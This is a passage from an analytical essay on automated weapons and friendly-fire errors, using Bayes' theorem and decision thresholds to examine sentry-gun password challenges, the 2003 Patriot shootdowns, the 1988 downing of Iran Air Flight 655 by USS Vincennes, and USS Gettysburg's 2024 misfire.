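At the first place, a silent person has only about a 2 per cent chance of being hostile. Harmless people rarely fail the challenge, but there are so many of them that their failures outnumber those of hostile people by about 50 to 1. At the second place, a silent person has a more than 99 per cent chance of being hostile. The gun, the challenge and the error rates are the same at both places, so the difference comes from the mix of harmless and hostile people who approach.

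The calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. It is simplest with odds, the chance that someone is hostile divided by the chance that he is harmless. Hostile people fail 19.8 times as often as harmless ones (99 divided by 5), so one failure multiplies the odds by 19.8. Odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 50, and odds of 9 to 1 become about 178 to 1.

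Velez-Green makes much the same point. He thinks the presumption of hostility is reasonable in the DMZ, but that a similar gun on the border between the United States and Mexico would "surely do more harm than good", because the vast majority of people who cross there illegally pose no military threat. SIPRI describes a similar disagreement among lawyers. Some hold that an automatic sentry gun is always unlawful because it can't tell civilians from soldiers. Others think it could be lawful where there is good reason to expect no civilians and force would be proportionate in the circumstances. The DMZ is the standard example.

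Yet manufacturers sell the same machine for very different places. In its brochure, Samsung recommends the SGR series for airports, seaports, power plants, dams and historic sites as well as borders, with the weapon as an optional extra. According to SecurityInformed, Samsung reported using the series successfully on the DMZ and in the Panama Canal Zone. At an airport, almost everybody who wanders into the wrong area is lost, so a machine that treated every intruder as hostile, as it would on the border, would be wrong about nearly everyone it challenged.

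Even the DMZ may be less hostile on an ordinary night than its reputation suggests. According to StrategyPage (2020), the "intruder" a Super aEgis II detects is usually a four-legged animal. Animal-recognition software filters out most of these, but any deer it mistakes for a person will fail the password test.

The failure rate for harmless people also varies from place to place. A figure of 5 per cent makes sense for a base where nearly everyone who belongs there has learned the password, but not for refugees, who have never heard it. If 90 per cent of the harmless people near a border fail the challenge, a failure multiplies the odds that someone is hostile by only 1.1. In a zone where 9 in 10 entrants are hostile, that raises the probability from 90 per cent to just under 91, so the password adds almost nothing to the presumption that entrants are hostile.

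### Why asking three times may not help

A designer who learns that a silent person has only a 2 per cent probability of being hostile might decide to repeat the challenge. This seems careful, and most escalation ladders work this way. Repetition alone also seems to turn a weak suspicion into a strong one. In the invented example with 1 hostile entrant in 1,000, the designer might reason that every failure multiplies the odds of hostility by 19.8. The probability would then be 28 per cent after two failures. After three, the odds would be 19.8 × 19.8 × 19.8 divided by 999, or about 7.8 to 1, which is a probability of about 89 per cent.

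The multiplication is valid only if the three failures are independent, meaning that a harmless person who has failed once is no more likely than any other harmless person to fail again. That would be roughly true if failures came from brief noises, such as a passing lorry. But someone who is deaf or, like the man at the gate, wearing headphones will keep failing for the same reason. If every harmless failure has a lasting cause of this kind, the same 5 per cent of harmless people who fail once will fail all three times, so the second and third failures add no information. The probability that a silent person is hostile then stays near 2 per cent however many times the gun repeats the challenge.

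Real failures probably have a mixture of lasting and passing causes, but even a few lasting ones are enough to make the calculation badly wrong. Suppose that 4 per cent of harmless people can never answer, and that passing noise causes another 1 per cent to fail. Repeating the challenge eliminates nearly all the failures caused by noise, but the people who can never answer are still silent after the third challenge. The probability that a silent person is hostile therefore rises only to about 2.4 per cent, not the 89 per cent that a designer who assumed independence would calculate.

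A second challenge provides new information if it can succeed where the first one failed. The spotlights in Samsung's brochure might alert a deaf man, but they wouldn't help someone with normal sight and hearing who never knew the password. The gun would have to accept some other sign of compliance from him, such as standing still or raising his hands.

The same mistake can happen when a person approves the shot. An operator who looks at the video and sees a child, or a rifle, adds new evidence. But if he only reads on his screen that the intruder has failed three challenges and confirms the order, he counts the gun's evidence twice. The incident record would show that the machine and the operator agreed, even though the operator had no other evidence.

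### How sure is sure enough?

A probability alone doesn't determine whether a guard should use force, because the two possible errors have different costs. Let *p* be the probability that the person is hostile, C_f the cost of a false alarm (here, using force on a harmless person) and C_m the cost of a miss (letting a hostile one through). If the guard uses force, there is a chance of 1 − *p* that the person is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_f. If the guard holds back, the expected cost is *p* × C_m. Force is the less costly choice only when *p* × C_m is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_f, which rearranges to:

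*p* > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If the two errors are equally bad, the guard should act when the person is more likely hostile than not, a threshold of 0.5. If a false alarm is ten times worse than a miss, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. At the place where 1 entrant in 1,000 is hostile, a silent person has a 2 per cent chance of being hostile, far below both thresholds. At the place where 9 in 10 are hostile, the chance is 99.4 per cent, above both.

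The repeated-challenge error can push the estimate past the threshold for firing. If a designer considers a false alarm and a miss equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. A designer who wrongly arrives at 89 per cent will then program the gun to fire, when the correct figure is about 2 per cent. If a false alarm is ten times worse than a miss, the threshold rises to about 91 per cent, and the gun holds its fire only because the mistaken estimate happens to fall just below it.

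Each response has its own threshold, because a false alarm does much less harm when the response is mild. Waking an operator over a lost hiker wastes a few minutes. If that is a hundredth as bad as missing an attacker, and the operator can still stop the attacker, the threshold for waking him is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. A 2 per cent chance of hostility is enough to wake him, but far too low to justify a shot. Rubber bullets, which can maim, need a threshold somewhere in between. The SGR-A1 could have chosen between an alarm, rubber bullets and live fire this way, requiring more evidence at each step, whereas escalating only because time has passed requires no further evidence.

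*Programmed to Obey* (2025), an article on the law of autonomous weapons, points out that the law of war permits force against legitimate targets but does not require it. It argues that the human ability to hold back when the rules allow an attack is central to how that law works. A soldier might spare a lone, frightened conscript who is plainly an enemy, but a gun that fires at a fixed threshold would shoot him unless its designers had planned for that case.

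### Nobody knows these numbers

One objection is that the formula depends on figures nobody has. No army knows what share of the people approaching a fence at night are hostile, and there is no agreed measure of how bad it is to kill a refugee or let a raid succeed. A commander could also pick numbers that justify what he already wanted to do, and the formula would make his preference look scientific.

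The objection is right about precision, but a commander who drops the formula and orders a gun to fire on every silent person still implicitly chooses the numbers. If 2 per cent of silent people are hostile, his order makes sense only if he considers a miss at least about 50 times as bad as killing a harmless person. He may believe that, for example if the fence protects a nuclear weapons store, but he ought to have to say so. Other people can then dispute his judgement, which is difficult when it is only implicit in a timer setting.

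A rough base rate is often enough, too. With the invented error rates of 99 and 5 per cent, and a false alarm ten times worse than a miss, one failed challenge justifies force only where more than about a third of entrants are hostile. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is about 5 per cent. The share of hostile entrants is clearly below both thresholds at an airport, and probably above both for an army fighting off an invasion, at least along the part of the border under attack.

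Owners can also improve their estimates by logging every challenge and later finding out who each person was. Within months, they will learn how often harmless people fail. The base rate of attackers is harder to measure, because attacks are rare and the enemy can change his plans. A peacetime count is little help in estimating the rate on the first night of a war, and once an enemy has stolen the password, the 99 per cent figure is wrong as well.

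In some cases, plausible estimates will still fall on both sides of the threshold. The DMZ on a quiet night may be one such case, because a person approaching the fence might be a commando or a defector, and neither would know the password. More calculation won't settle which it is, but an operator with a camera might, if the gun waits for one. The Super aEgis II's customers were in effect paying for the gun to wait.

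## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, local time, in the first days of the Iraq War, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The aircrew would probably have survived if the battery had waited a little longer before firing. A Patriot battery has a radar that tracks objects in the air, a computer that classifies them, and a crew in a van who control the missile launchers. Its task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no orders to fight aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

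The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's IFF transponder before the engines started and found that it worked. On the way home the navigator checked that the switches were set correctly, and the pilot began his descent. A symbol on the Patriot battery's screen then showed an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew queried the object's transponder, got no reply and fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both men on board, Kevin Main and David Williams (MIT Technology Review, *Preventing "Fratricide"*, 2005).

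The inquiry concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not trigger a warning in the cockpit. It found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any query during the mission. Pilots had a procedure for returning without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew that theirs had failed. IFF queries pass between machines, so Main and Williams could not have noticed the challenge. They were already flying at the published speed and height for a return to the base.

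A second, unencrypted form of IFF called Mode 1 might have helped. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used it, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The inquiry suspected this was partly because the battery was isolated. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. With a fuller picture of the air traffic, they would probably have recognised the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working without its headquarters, although people still made the decision to fire.

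The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the inquiry. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments, but neither source explains why they differ. The inquiry found that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

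### Criteria for every missile in the world

The computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The inquiry called its criteria for anti-radiation missiles "very broad", as they covered the many types available worldwide. A Tornado descending towards its own base met these criteria. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

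Broad criteria make some sense because intelligence about an enemy's weapons can be wrong, and a battery that loses its radar can no longer protect the troops behind it from ballistic missiles. But every type of missile added to the list makes it more likely that an ordinary aircraft will match, and this battery stood near a route that friendly aircraft used to return. The inquiry noted that the Tornado might have taken a different route if the planners had considered where the batteries were and how far their missiles reached.

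The missing transponder reply also carried too much weight. It had already contributed to the label "anti-radiation missile", so a crew member who saw the label and then noted the silent transponder had not found a second piece of evidence.

US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures and rules of engagement. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators found no negligence and that nobody faced charges or discipline. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, likewise told Parliament that the battery misidentified the Tornado "in following its self-defence rules of engagement" (Caplin, 2004).

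The shootdown was a case of literal rule-following, though a less clear-cut one than *Watchbird*, because the transponder had failed. The self-defence rule existed to protect the battery from missiles, and the crew applied it correctly to an aircraft that was no danger to them. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, while the British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the crew's training. Someone who relied only on the American explanation might repair the transponders and leave the classification criteria unchanged.

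### The pilot who fired back

On 24 March, a day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an AGM-88 missile at the battery. The missile damaged the radar, and Central Command reported no American casualties, according to the AP. The Defense Science Board says the pilot's side believed the battery belonged to the enemy. An expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* said the pilot had done the right thing. The expert thought he probably knew that a missile radar was tracking him, but perhaps not that it was American.

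The AGM-88 is an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon that the battery's self-defence rule was meant to guard against. The battery caused its own side to fire a real one at it by locking on to a friendly aircraft.

An escalation ladder looks safe to its designer partly because the early steps, such as locking a radar on to an aircraft, hurt nobody and leave the missile crew free not to fire. But a pilot would expect a lock just before a missile launch, and he may have only seconds to react. His precautions can then look hostile from the ground. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes a historian's account of allied crews who, when Patriot radars locked on to them, dropped chaff (metal strips that confuse radar), manoeuvred aggressively and made frantic calls to airborne controllers to get the lock broken. Of these responses, only the calls could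 clear up the misunderstanding, and they had to go through a third party.

The F-16 pilot's reasoning also resembled the battery's. Each side met something that behaved like a threat and had not shown itself to be friendly, and each had permission to defend itself. Nobody died this time. The exchange might still have happened if either side had followed its own rule more strictly.

### An order to get ready

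On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala as Lieutenant Nathan White was flying it back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. According to Central Command's account in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the command centre mistakenly designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident".

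The two batteries' reports probably deserved less confidence than the operators gave them. In *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, Ding (2024) explains that when Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false ballistic missile track. If this interference produced both reports, the second did little to confirm the first. The operators made the same error as a designer who treats a deaf man's failure to answer three shouts as three separate signs of hostility.

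A Patriot can run in a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, or in an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. After the Tornado's loss, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could be fired until someone had taken a second look.

When the reports came in, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so making a launcher ready removed the last obstacle to firing. The tactical director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor's seeker, searching for a ballistic missile that wasn't there, found White's jet. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that White's father later said his son had radioed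 that he saw two launches and had tried to evade them, but had less than ten seconds.

Of the three incidents, this one came closest to a machine firing by itself. People had confirmed the false track and someone had given an order, but according to Hawley, nobody had decided to shoot. The standby arrangement, which was meant to return control over firing to a person, turned a routine order to prepare into a firing command.

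It is also less clear than in the Tornado case that the crews followed their rules. Central Command concluded that they had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but its summary, as quoted by NBC News, gave no details. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers that judgement hindsight, and Central Command took no disciplinary action.

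### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The two mistakes killed three aircrew and made up 18 per cent of the engagements. Ding counts three mistakes in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent, by including the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot never fired.

The same two mistakes look extremely rare when measured against the number of flights or sightings. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. The Defense Science Board points out that with about 60 Patriot units deployed, there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. If there were two million, one in a million led to a fatal mistake.

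The gap comes from the base rate, as with the sentry gun's password. A pilot cares about the share of flights that end in a shootdown, while an operator cares about the share of targets that are friendly. If Iraq had fired 198 missiles at defended areas and the Patriots had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been 1 per cent of engagements. If Iraq had fired none, the mistakes would have been 100 per cent of engagements, though the classifier would have been no better or worse. The Board put the actual ratio at about 4,000 friendly sorties to every enemy missile.

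The 18 per cent also combines two labels with very different records:

| Label given by the system | US engagements | Enemy missiles | Friendly aircraft hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Anti-radiation missile | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The only time a US crew fired at a supposed anti-radiation missile, they hit a friendly aircraft. This is consistent with the British finding that the criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad, but one engagement is far too few to estimate an error rate.

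The Defense Science Board nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one, while the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claims nine out of nine. None of the nine missiles killed anyone or did any damage. There were fears that Iraq might use chemical warheads, so a commander could reasonably have considered a missed missile much worse than a lost aircraft.

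But the Patriots' nine successes are a poor defence of the rule that led to the deaths of Main and Williams. The computer had classified their Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, while every Iraqi missile the US crews stopped was ballistic. Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have prevented any of these successes.

### "Absolute trust in automation"

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could be alert at the right moment. He described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried about a lack of vigilance and what he called "absolute trust in automation".

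John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, led the study. In 2004 his team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. They traced the accidents to decisions made long before the war. As engineers automated more of the system, they left operators the tasks the computer couldn't handle and paid little attention to whether people could do them. Operational tests had already shown that the computer sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training did not include the warnings about it.

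Because Patriot appeared to have done well against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, air defence units afterwards taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Training consisted largely of what the Army's inquiry called "rote drills", and units often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Hawley calls the result automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on the machine's recommendations.

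The Ministry of Defence calls the crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", while FlightGlobal calls them "newly trained". Both descriptions could be true. The British inquiry adds that their training had concentrated on generic threats and had not taught them to identify false alarms, so a soldier who had completed it might never have practised questioning what the screen showed.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were watching their screen, noticed the symbol and checked for an IFF reply, so "vigilance" may be a misleading word for what was missing. More alertness of that kind might have made them fire sooner. They needed a reason to suspect the label and another source of information to check it against, and had little of either.

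Ding therefore doubts that better crews would have made much difference, since the system's identification problems left them very little time or information to overrule it. He blames the way the Army bought its software. Raytheon, the main contractor, developed Patriot's upgrades in a fixed sequence, and soldiers tried the product only near the end, when it was too late to change the basic design. Yet the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, by the British estimate. Waiting would probably have been enough to prevent the shootdown, and a crew trained to expect false alarms might have waited. The ghost track near Karbala supports Ding's argument better, because two batteries and a headquarters all saw it.

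Hawley partly agrees with him about procurement, and the laboratory's study explicitly warned against blaming the soldiers too much, so it should not be treated as a verdict on them. The study was Hawley's explanation of two accidents after the event, not an experiment, and he had held this view of Patriot for years. In his favour, he had set it out in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a senior member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

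The Defense Science Board separately reached similar conclusions. It found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks but not to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It also found that the encrypted IFF system, Mode 4, had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Finally, it criticised air defence systems for sharing so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

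### What changed

The most drastic change came during the war. After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Batteries that could previously fire without an answer from headquarters now had to wait for specific permission, and a ballistic missile might arrive first. Hawley writes that the decision took Patriot out of the fight and that it was lucky no more ballistic missiles came. The Air Force still held that authority in 2017.

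Britain concentrated on making a failed transponder noticeable. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that a control authority query every aircraft's IFF after take-off and get a positive reply, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning work for every type of IFF failure. With either measure, Main and Williams might have known that they needed the procedure for flying without IFF. The Defense Science Board also recommended safe return corridors, which would let an aircraft with a dead transponder show it was friendly by where it flew.

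The US Army added satellite radio links to battalion headquarters and improved the classification software. It changed the chain of command to increase oversight of decisions to fire, and used examples like those from Iraq to teach crews to question the computer's labels. The Defense Science Board had wanted a broader shift from a largely automatic system to one in which operators controlled the main steps.

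Hawley's team observed a test of new Patriot software, with crews training from late 2005 into the summer of 2006. The software was meant to correct many of the faults exposed in Iraq, but simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", and many of the same human problems reappeared. These results support Hawley more strongly than the original accidents do, because the Army had by then been told what to look for. The request to release the software mostly left out the human performance problems.

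By 2017, Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army accepted the system could be wrong. But the Army had not lengthened training substantially, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when crews faced something they had not practised.

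## Two warships: unheard warnings and a broken identification system

The Patriot crews in Iraq trusted a computer that had labelled friendly aircraft as missiles. In an earlier case, on 3 July 1988, the computer aboard the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* correctly tracked an Iranian airliner climbing away from its airport, but sailors at the ship's consoles reported a fighter descending towards them. *Vincennes* fired two missiles at the airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed all 290 people on board.

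The ship's combat system, Aegis, follows many aircraft at once and helps guide missiles to them. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that the Navy had never advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type. He was endorsing the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. None of the automatic alerts set up on *Vincennes* that day went off during the engagement, and it was people who decided that the airliner was hostile.

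They were in the middle of a gunfight with Iranian speedboats in the Strait of Hormuz. The Airbus took off for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. It was inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor but a few miles off the centre line, and the ship's captain expected airliners to fly along that line. The flight lasted about seven minutes.

American orders for the Gulf labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The Korean sentry gun similarly treats everyone in its zone as hostile, but the Gulf orders also covered scheduled civilian flights, and Bandar Abbas had ten that day. The Navy also had in mind a 1987 attack in which an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* by mistake. New rules after that attack stressed that captains did not have to wait until someone shot at them.

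### Nine warnings

Fogarty's team reconstructed the warnings from recordings. *Vincennes* sent all of them except the eighth, which came from a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*.

| Minutes after take-off (approximate) | Frequency | How the ship addressed the aircraft | Could Flight 655 receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Military | "Unidentified Iranian aircraft", with course, speed and altitude | No |
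| 3 | Civil | "Unknown aircraft", with course, speed and position | Yes |
| 4 | Military | "Iranian fighter" | No |
| 4 | Civil | "Unidentified aircraft", with course, speed and altitude | Yes |
| 5 | Military | "Iran aircraft fighter" | No |
| 5 | Civil | "Unknown aircraft", with course, speed and altitude | Yes |
| 5 | Military | "Iranian F-14" | No |
| 6 | Civil | By its transponder code | Yes |
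| 7 | Military | By course and speed | No |

The military sent its warnings on the distress frequency of 243 megahertz. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, counted seven warnings and the Navy counted five, according to UPI (1988). The difference hardly matters, because ICAO found that the airliner had no equipment to receive that frequency.

The Navy knew that airliners would not reply on this military channel. It had briefed ships arriving in the Gulf that "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft". An Iranian fighter and an Iranian airliner would both stay silent, so silence could not help tell them apart. In the calculation used for the sentry gun's password, silence multiplies the odds of hostility by one, which leaves them unchanged.

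The crew's apparent failure to monitor the civil distress frequency, 121.5 megahertz, is harder to judge. ICAO found that the airline had told its crews to monitor the frequency, and Crowe called the failure significantly negligent. Fogarty thought the pilot probably wasn't listening because he was busy climbing and had to talk to two control centres. In its conclusions, published as *Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989), ICAO raised no doubts about the crew's qualifications or fitness to fly.

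Even if he was listening, a pilot on a scheduled flight in his own corridor might not have realised that a warning to an "unknown aircraft" was meant for him. Fogarty concluded that the Navy's standard warnings were ambiguous because they did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

The pilot had set his transponder to the code 6760 on instructions from the control tower, and *Vincennes*' system received that code throughout the flight. The code would have been a better way to address the airliner, but none of the ship's warnings mentioned it. Only *Sides* addressed the airliner by its code, about 40 seconds before the missiles hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Warning to Iran Jet Came Seconds Before Attack, Report Says*. By the Navy's timeline, the captain of *Vincennes* turned his firing key 38 seconds before the hit, so even an immediate reply might have been too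 late.

Obeying a warning could be dangerous too. On 8 June, less than a month earlier, the frigate USS *Halyburton* had challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot acknowledged the challenge, turned as ordered and almost immediately had a near miss with another civilian aircraft. After that, an airline pilot would have had good reason to check with air traffic control before turning, and checking takes time.

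*Vincennes* could not check directly with air traffic control. American ships in the Gulf had a single radio for the civil band, tuned to the distress frequency, and changing its preset channels could take an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing* reports that ICAO found the ship had no way to hear the airliner's conversations with controllers. In the last minute of the flight, the pilot was silent on the channels *Vincennes* was monitoring but was making a routine position report to Bandar Abbas.

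### What the orders said about silence

The Navy's orders called for escalating warnings. If an aircraft did not answer the radio, the ship was to get its attention in other ways, such as locking on with fire-control radar, shooting flares, flashing searchlights or firing warning shots. The instruction on self-defence came only after these steps, and it began, "If you are confident that the warning has been received".

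A challenge works only if that condition is met, and nobody on *Vincennes* had good grounds for thinking it was. Fogarty wrote that a ship's crew can't know whether an aircraft has heard a challenge unless it replies or turns away. *Sides* locked its fire-control radar on to the Airbus. A fighter pilot might have noticed, but airliners don't normally carry equipment that detects such a lock, so it warned the pilots no better than the challenges on the military frequency had.

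A captain did not have to complete the ladder if he judged an attack imminent, and Fogarty found that Captain Will Rogers of *Vincennes* had applied the rules correctly. But Rogers counted the missing reply among his reasons for firing, and Crowe later listed the unanswered warnings among the main problems Rogers had faced. Both men treated the lack of a reply as a sign of danger, though it was at best a weak one.

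The captain of *Sides* faced much the same silence but reached a different conclusion. He too had heard that the aircraft was an F-14, an American-built fighter that Iran also flew. He judged it no threat to his ship, partly because it wasn't heading for *Sides*, it was giving off no radar signals, and F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships. His task was easier, since the aircraft was heading for *Vincennes*, but his judgment shows that a captain didn't have to treat silence as a sign of attack.

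American crews had little chance to learn how airliners react to challenges. In the month before the shootdown, the Gulf force issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones, although more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week.

### A climbing airliner, reported as a descending fighter

The F-14 label probably came from a real signal sent by another aircraft. The identification operator used a device that queried transponders within a chosen patch of sky. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the patch stayed near the airport, where a military aircraft was probably on the ground. Unusual atmospheric conditions carried radio signals much further than normal. His display briefly showed a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, and he announced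 an F-14. Aegis recorded only the civilian code.

The recorded data show the airliner climbing without interruption to 13,500 feet, where the missiles hit it. But in the last 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, an operator reported that it was descending. Fogarty suggested that the operator had confused altitude with range on his small numerical display. The range was falling because the airliner was flying towards the ship. Navy medical experts suggested that the operator was already convinced he was watching an attack and unconsciously made the data fit that belief.

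Three other people on watch supported the report of a descent, though Crowe noted that they may not have reached this conclusion independently. The agreement looked even stronger because one supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at a range of six miles. The airliner passed through that altitude only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles struck.

Rogers was concentrating on the speedboats and relied on an officer beside him for information about aircraft. The officer could have seen the true altitude on his console, but he told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Trusting these people was generally reasonable, since he had worked with them for a long time and they had been reliable, but it failed here because they were all passing on the same mistake.

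About three minutes before the missiles hit, an officer jumped up and correctly suggested to Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label, and the engagement went ahead. On *Sides*, two men recognised the aircraft as the regular Iranian passenger flight. They said they had told their tactical officer, who did not remember hearing it.

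The weapons controls gave nobody a reason to reconsider, because they required people to authorise the shot but did not require anyone to check whether the target was a fighter. One operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar, but the system blocked him because another officer, who kept pressing the wrong button, had not finished authorising the engagement.

### Would the right data have saved the airliner?

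The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much these mistakes mattered. Crowe thought they were not critical. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He also doubted that the altitude report was decisive, because even a climbing aircraft could have attacked from that height. But General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

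Fogarty's report partly supports Crist. It describes altitude as one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, and concludes that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. Rogers had also shown that he would wait, since he had permission to fire at 20 miles if the aircraft did not respond to warnings but held off until it was about ten miles away.

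If Crowe was right, the case against the rule is stronger, because an aircraft that came from Iran, flew towards the ship and didn't answer would have been in mortal danger even if the crew had read every screen correctly. An airliner on that route could hardly avoid meeting the first two conditions. Crowe wrote that Rogers was entitled to suspect the aircraft until someone proved otherwise, and that "the proof never came". He did not explain how the pilots could have provided proof if they didn't know they were being asked for it.

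The American authorities blamed nobody on the ship. Fogarty found no negligence and said Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly into a battle, while Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran. The Pentagon's first public account had been badly wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe initially said the aircraft was diving and flying outside its normal corridor.

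Some of the changes addressed the causes. Crist promised to correct the order that labelled all aircraft from Iran as assumed enemies. Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the ship's large screens and making the transponder query follow the selected aircraft. Aegis had recorded the correct altitude, but the large screens couldn't show it, and an officer had to look elsewhere to find it. The usual summary that the machine was right and the people were wrong is therefore only partly right.

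### USS *Gettysburg* and the missing replies

Thirty-six years later, at about two in the morning on 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, was in the Red Sea with the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The carrier's aircraft had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles. *Gettysburg*'s crew mistook two of the carrier's returning F/A-18s for cruise missiles and fired at both.

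The crew of one jet, which was serving as a tanker, watched the missile rise and at first assumed it was aimed at a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected just before it hit, and survived. A second F/A-18 had recently taken fuel from the tanker. Its pilot switched on his afterburners, and the missile chasing him ran out of fuel and passed one or two plane lengths behind, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. *Gettysburg* also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

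IFF and Link 16, a data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities, should have shown the crew that the jets were friendly, but both had been failing for weeks. Link 16 had gone down for about three hours that evening, and the IFF display sometimes showed old data or failed to match replies to the right tracks. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage for a helicopter landing and restored it only shortly before it fired. The radar plane overhead was having problems too.

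The sailors on duty did not know that IFF wasn't working, and *Gettysburg*'s observers believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. According to Marine Corps Times, the ship tagged the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly.

Some invented numbers show why it matters whether operators know about such a fault. Suppose that enemy missiles never answer an IFF query, and that friendly jets fail to answer 5 per cent of the time when the system works. A missing reply then multiplies the odds of a threat by 20. If the ship's own equipment is broken, friendly jets never seem to answer either, so a missing reply leaves the odds unchanged. An operator who doesn't know about the fault still multiplies by 20, because the display looks the same to him in both cases.

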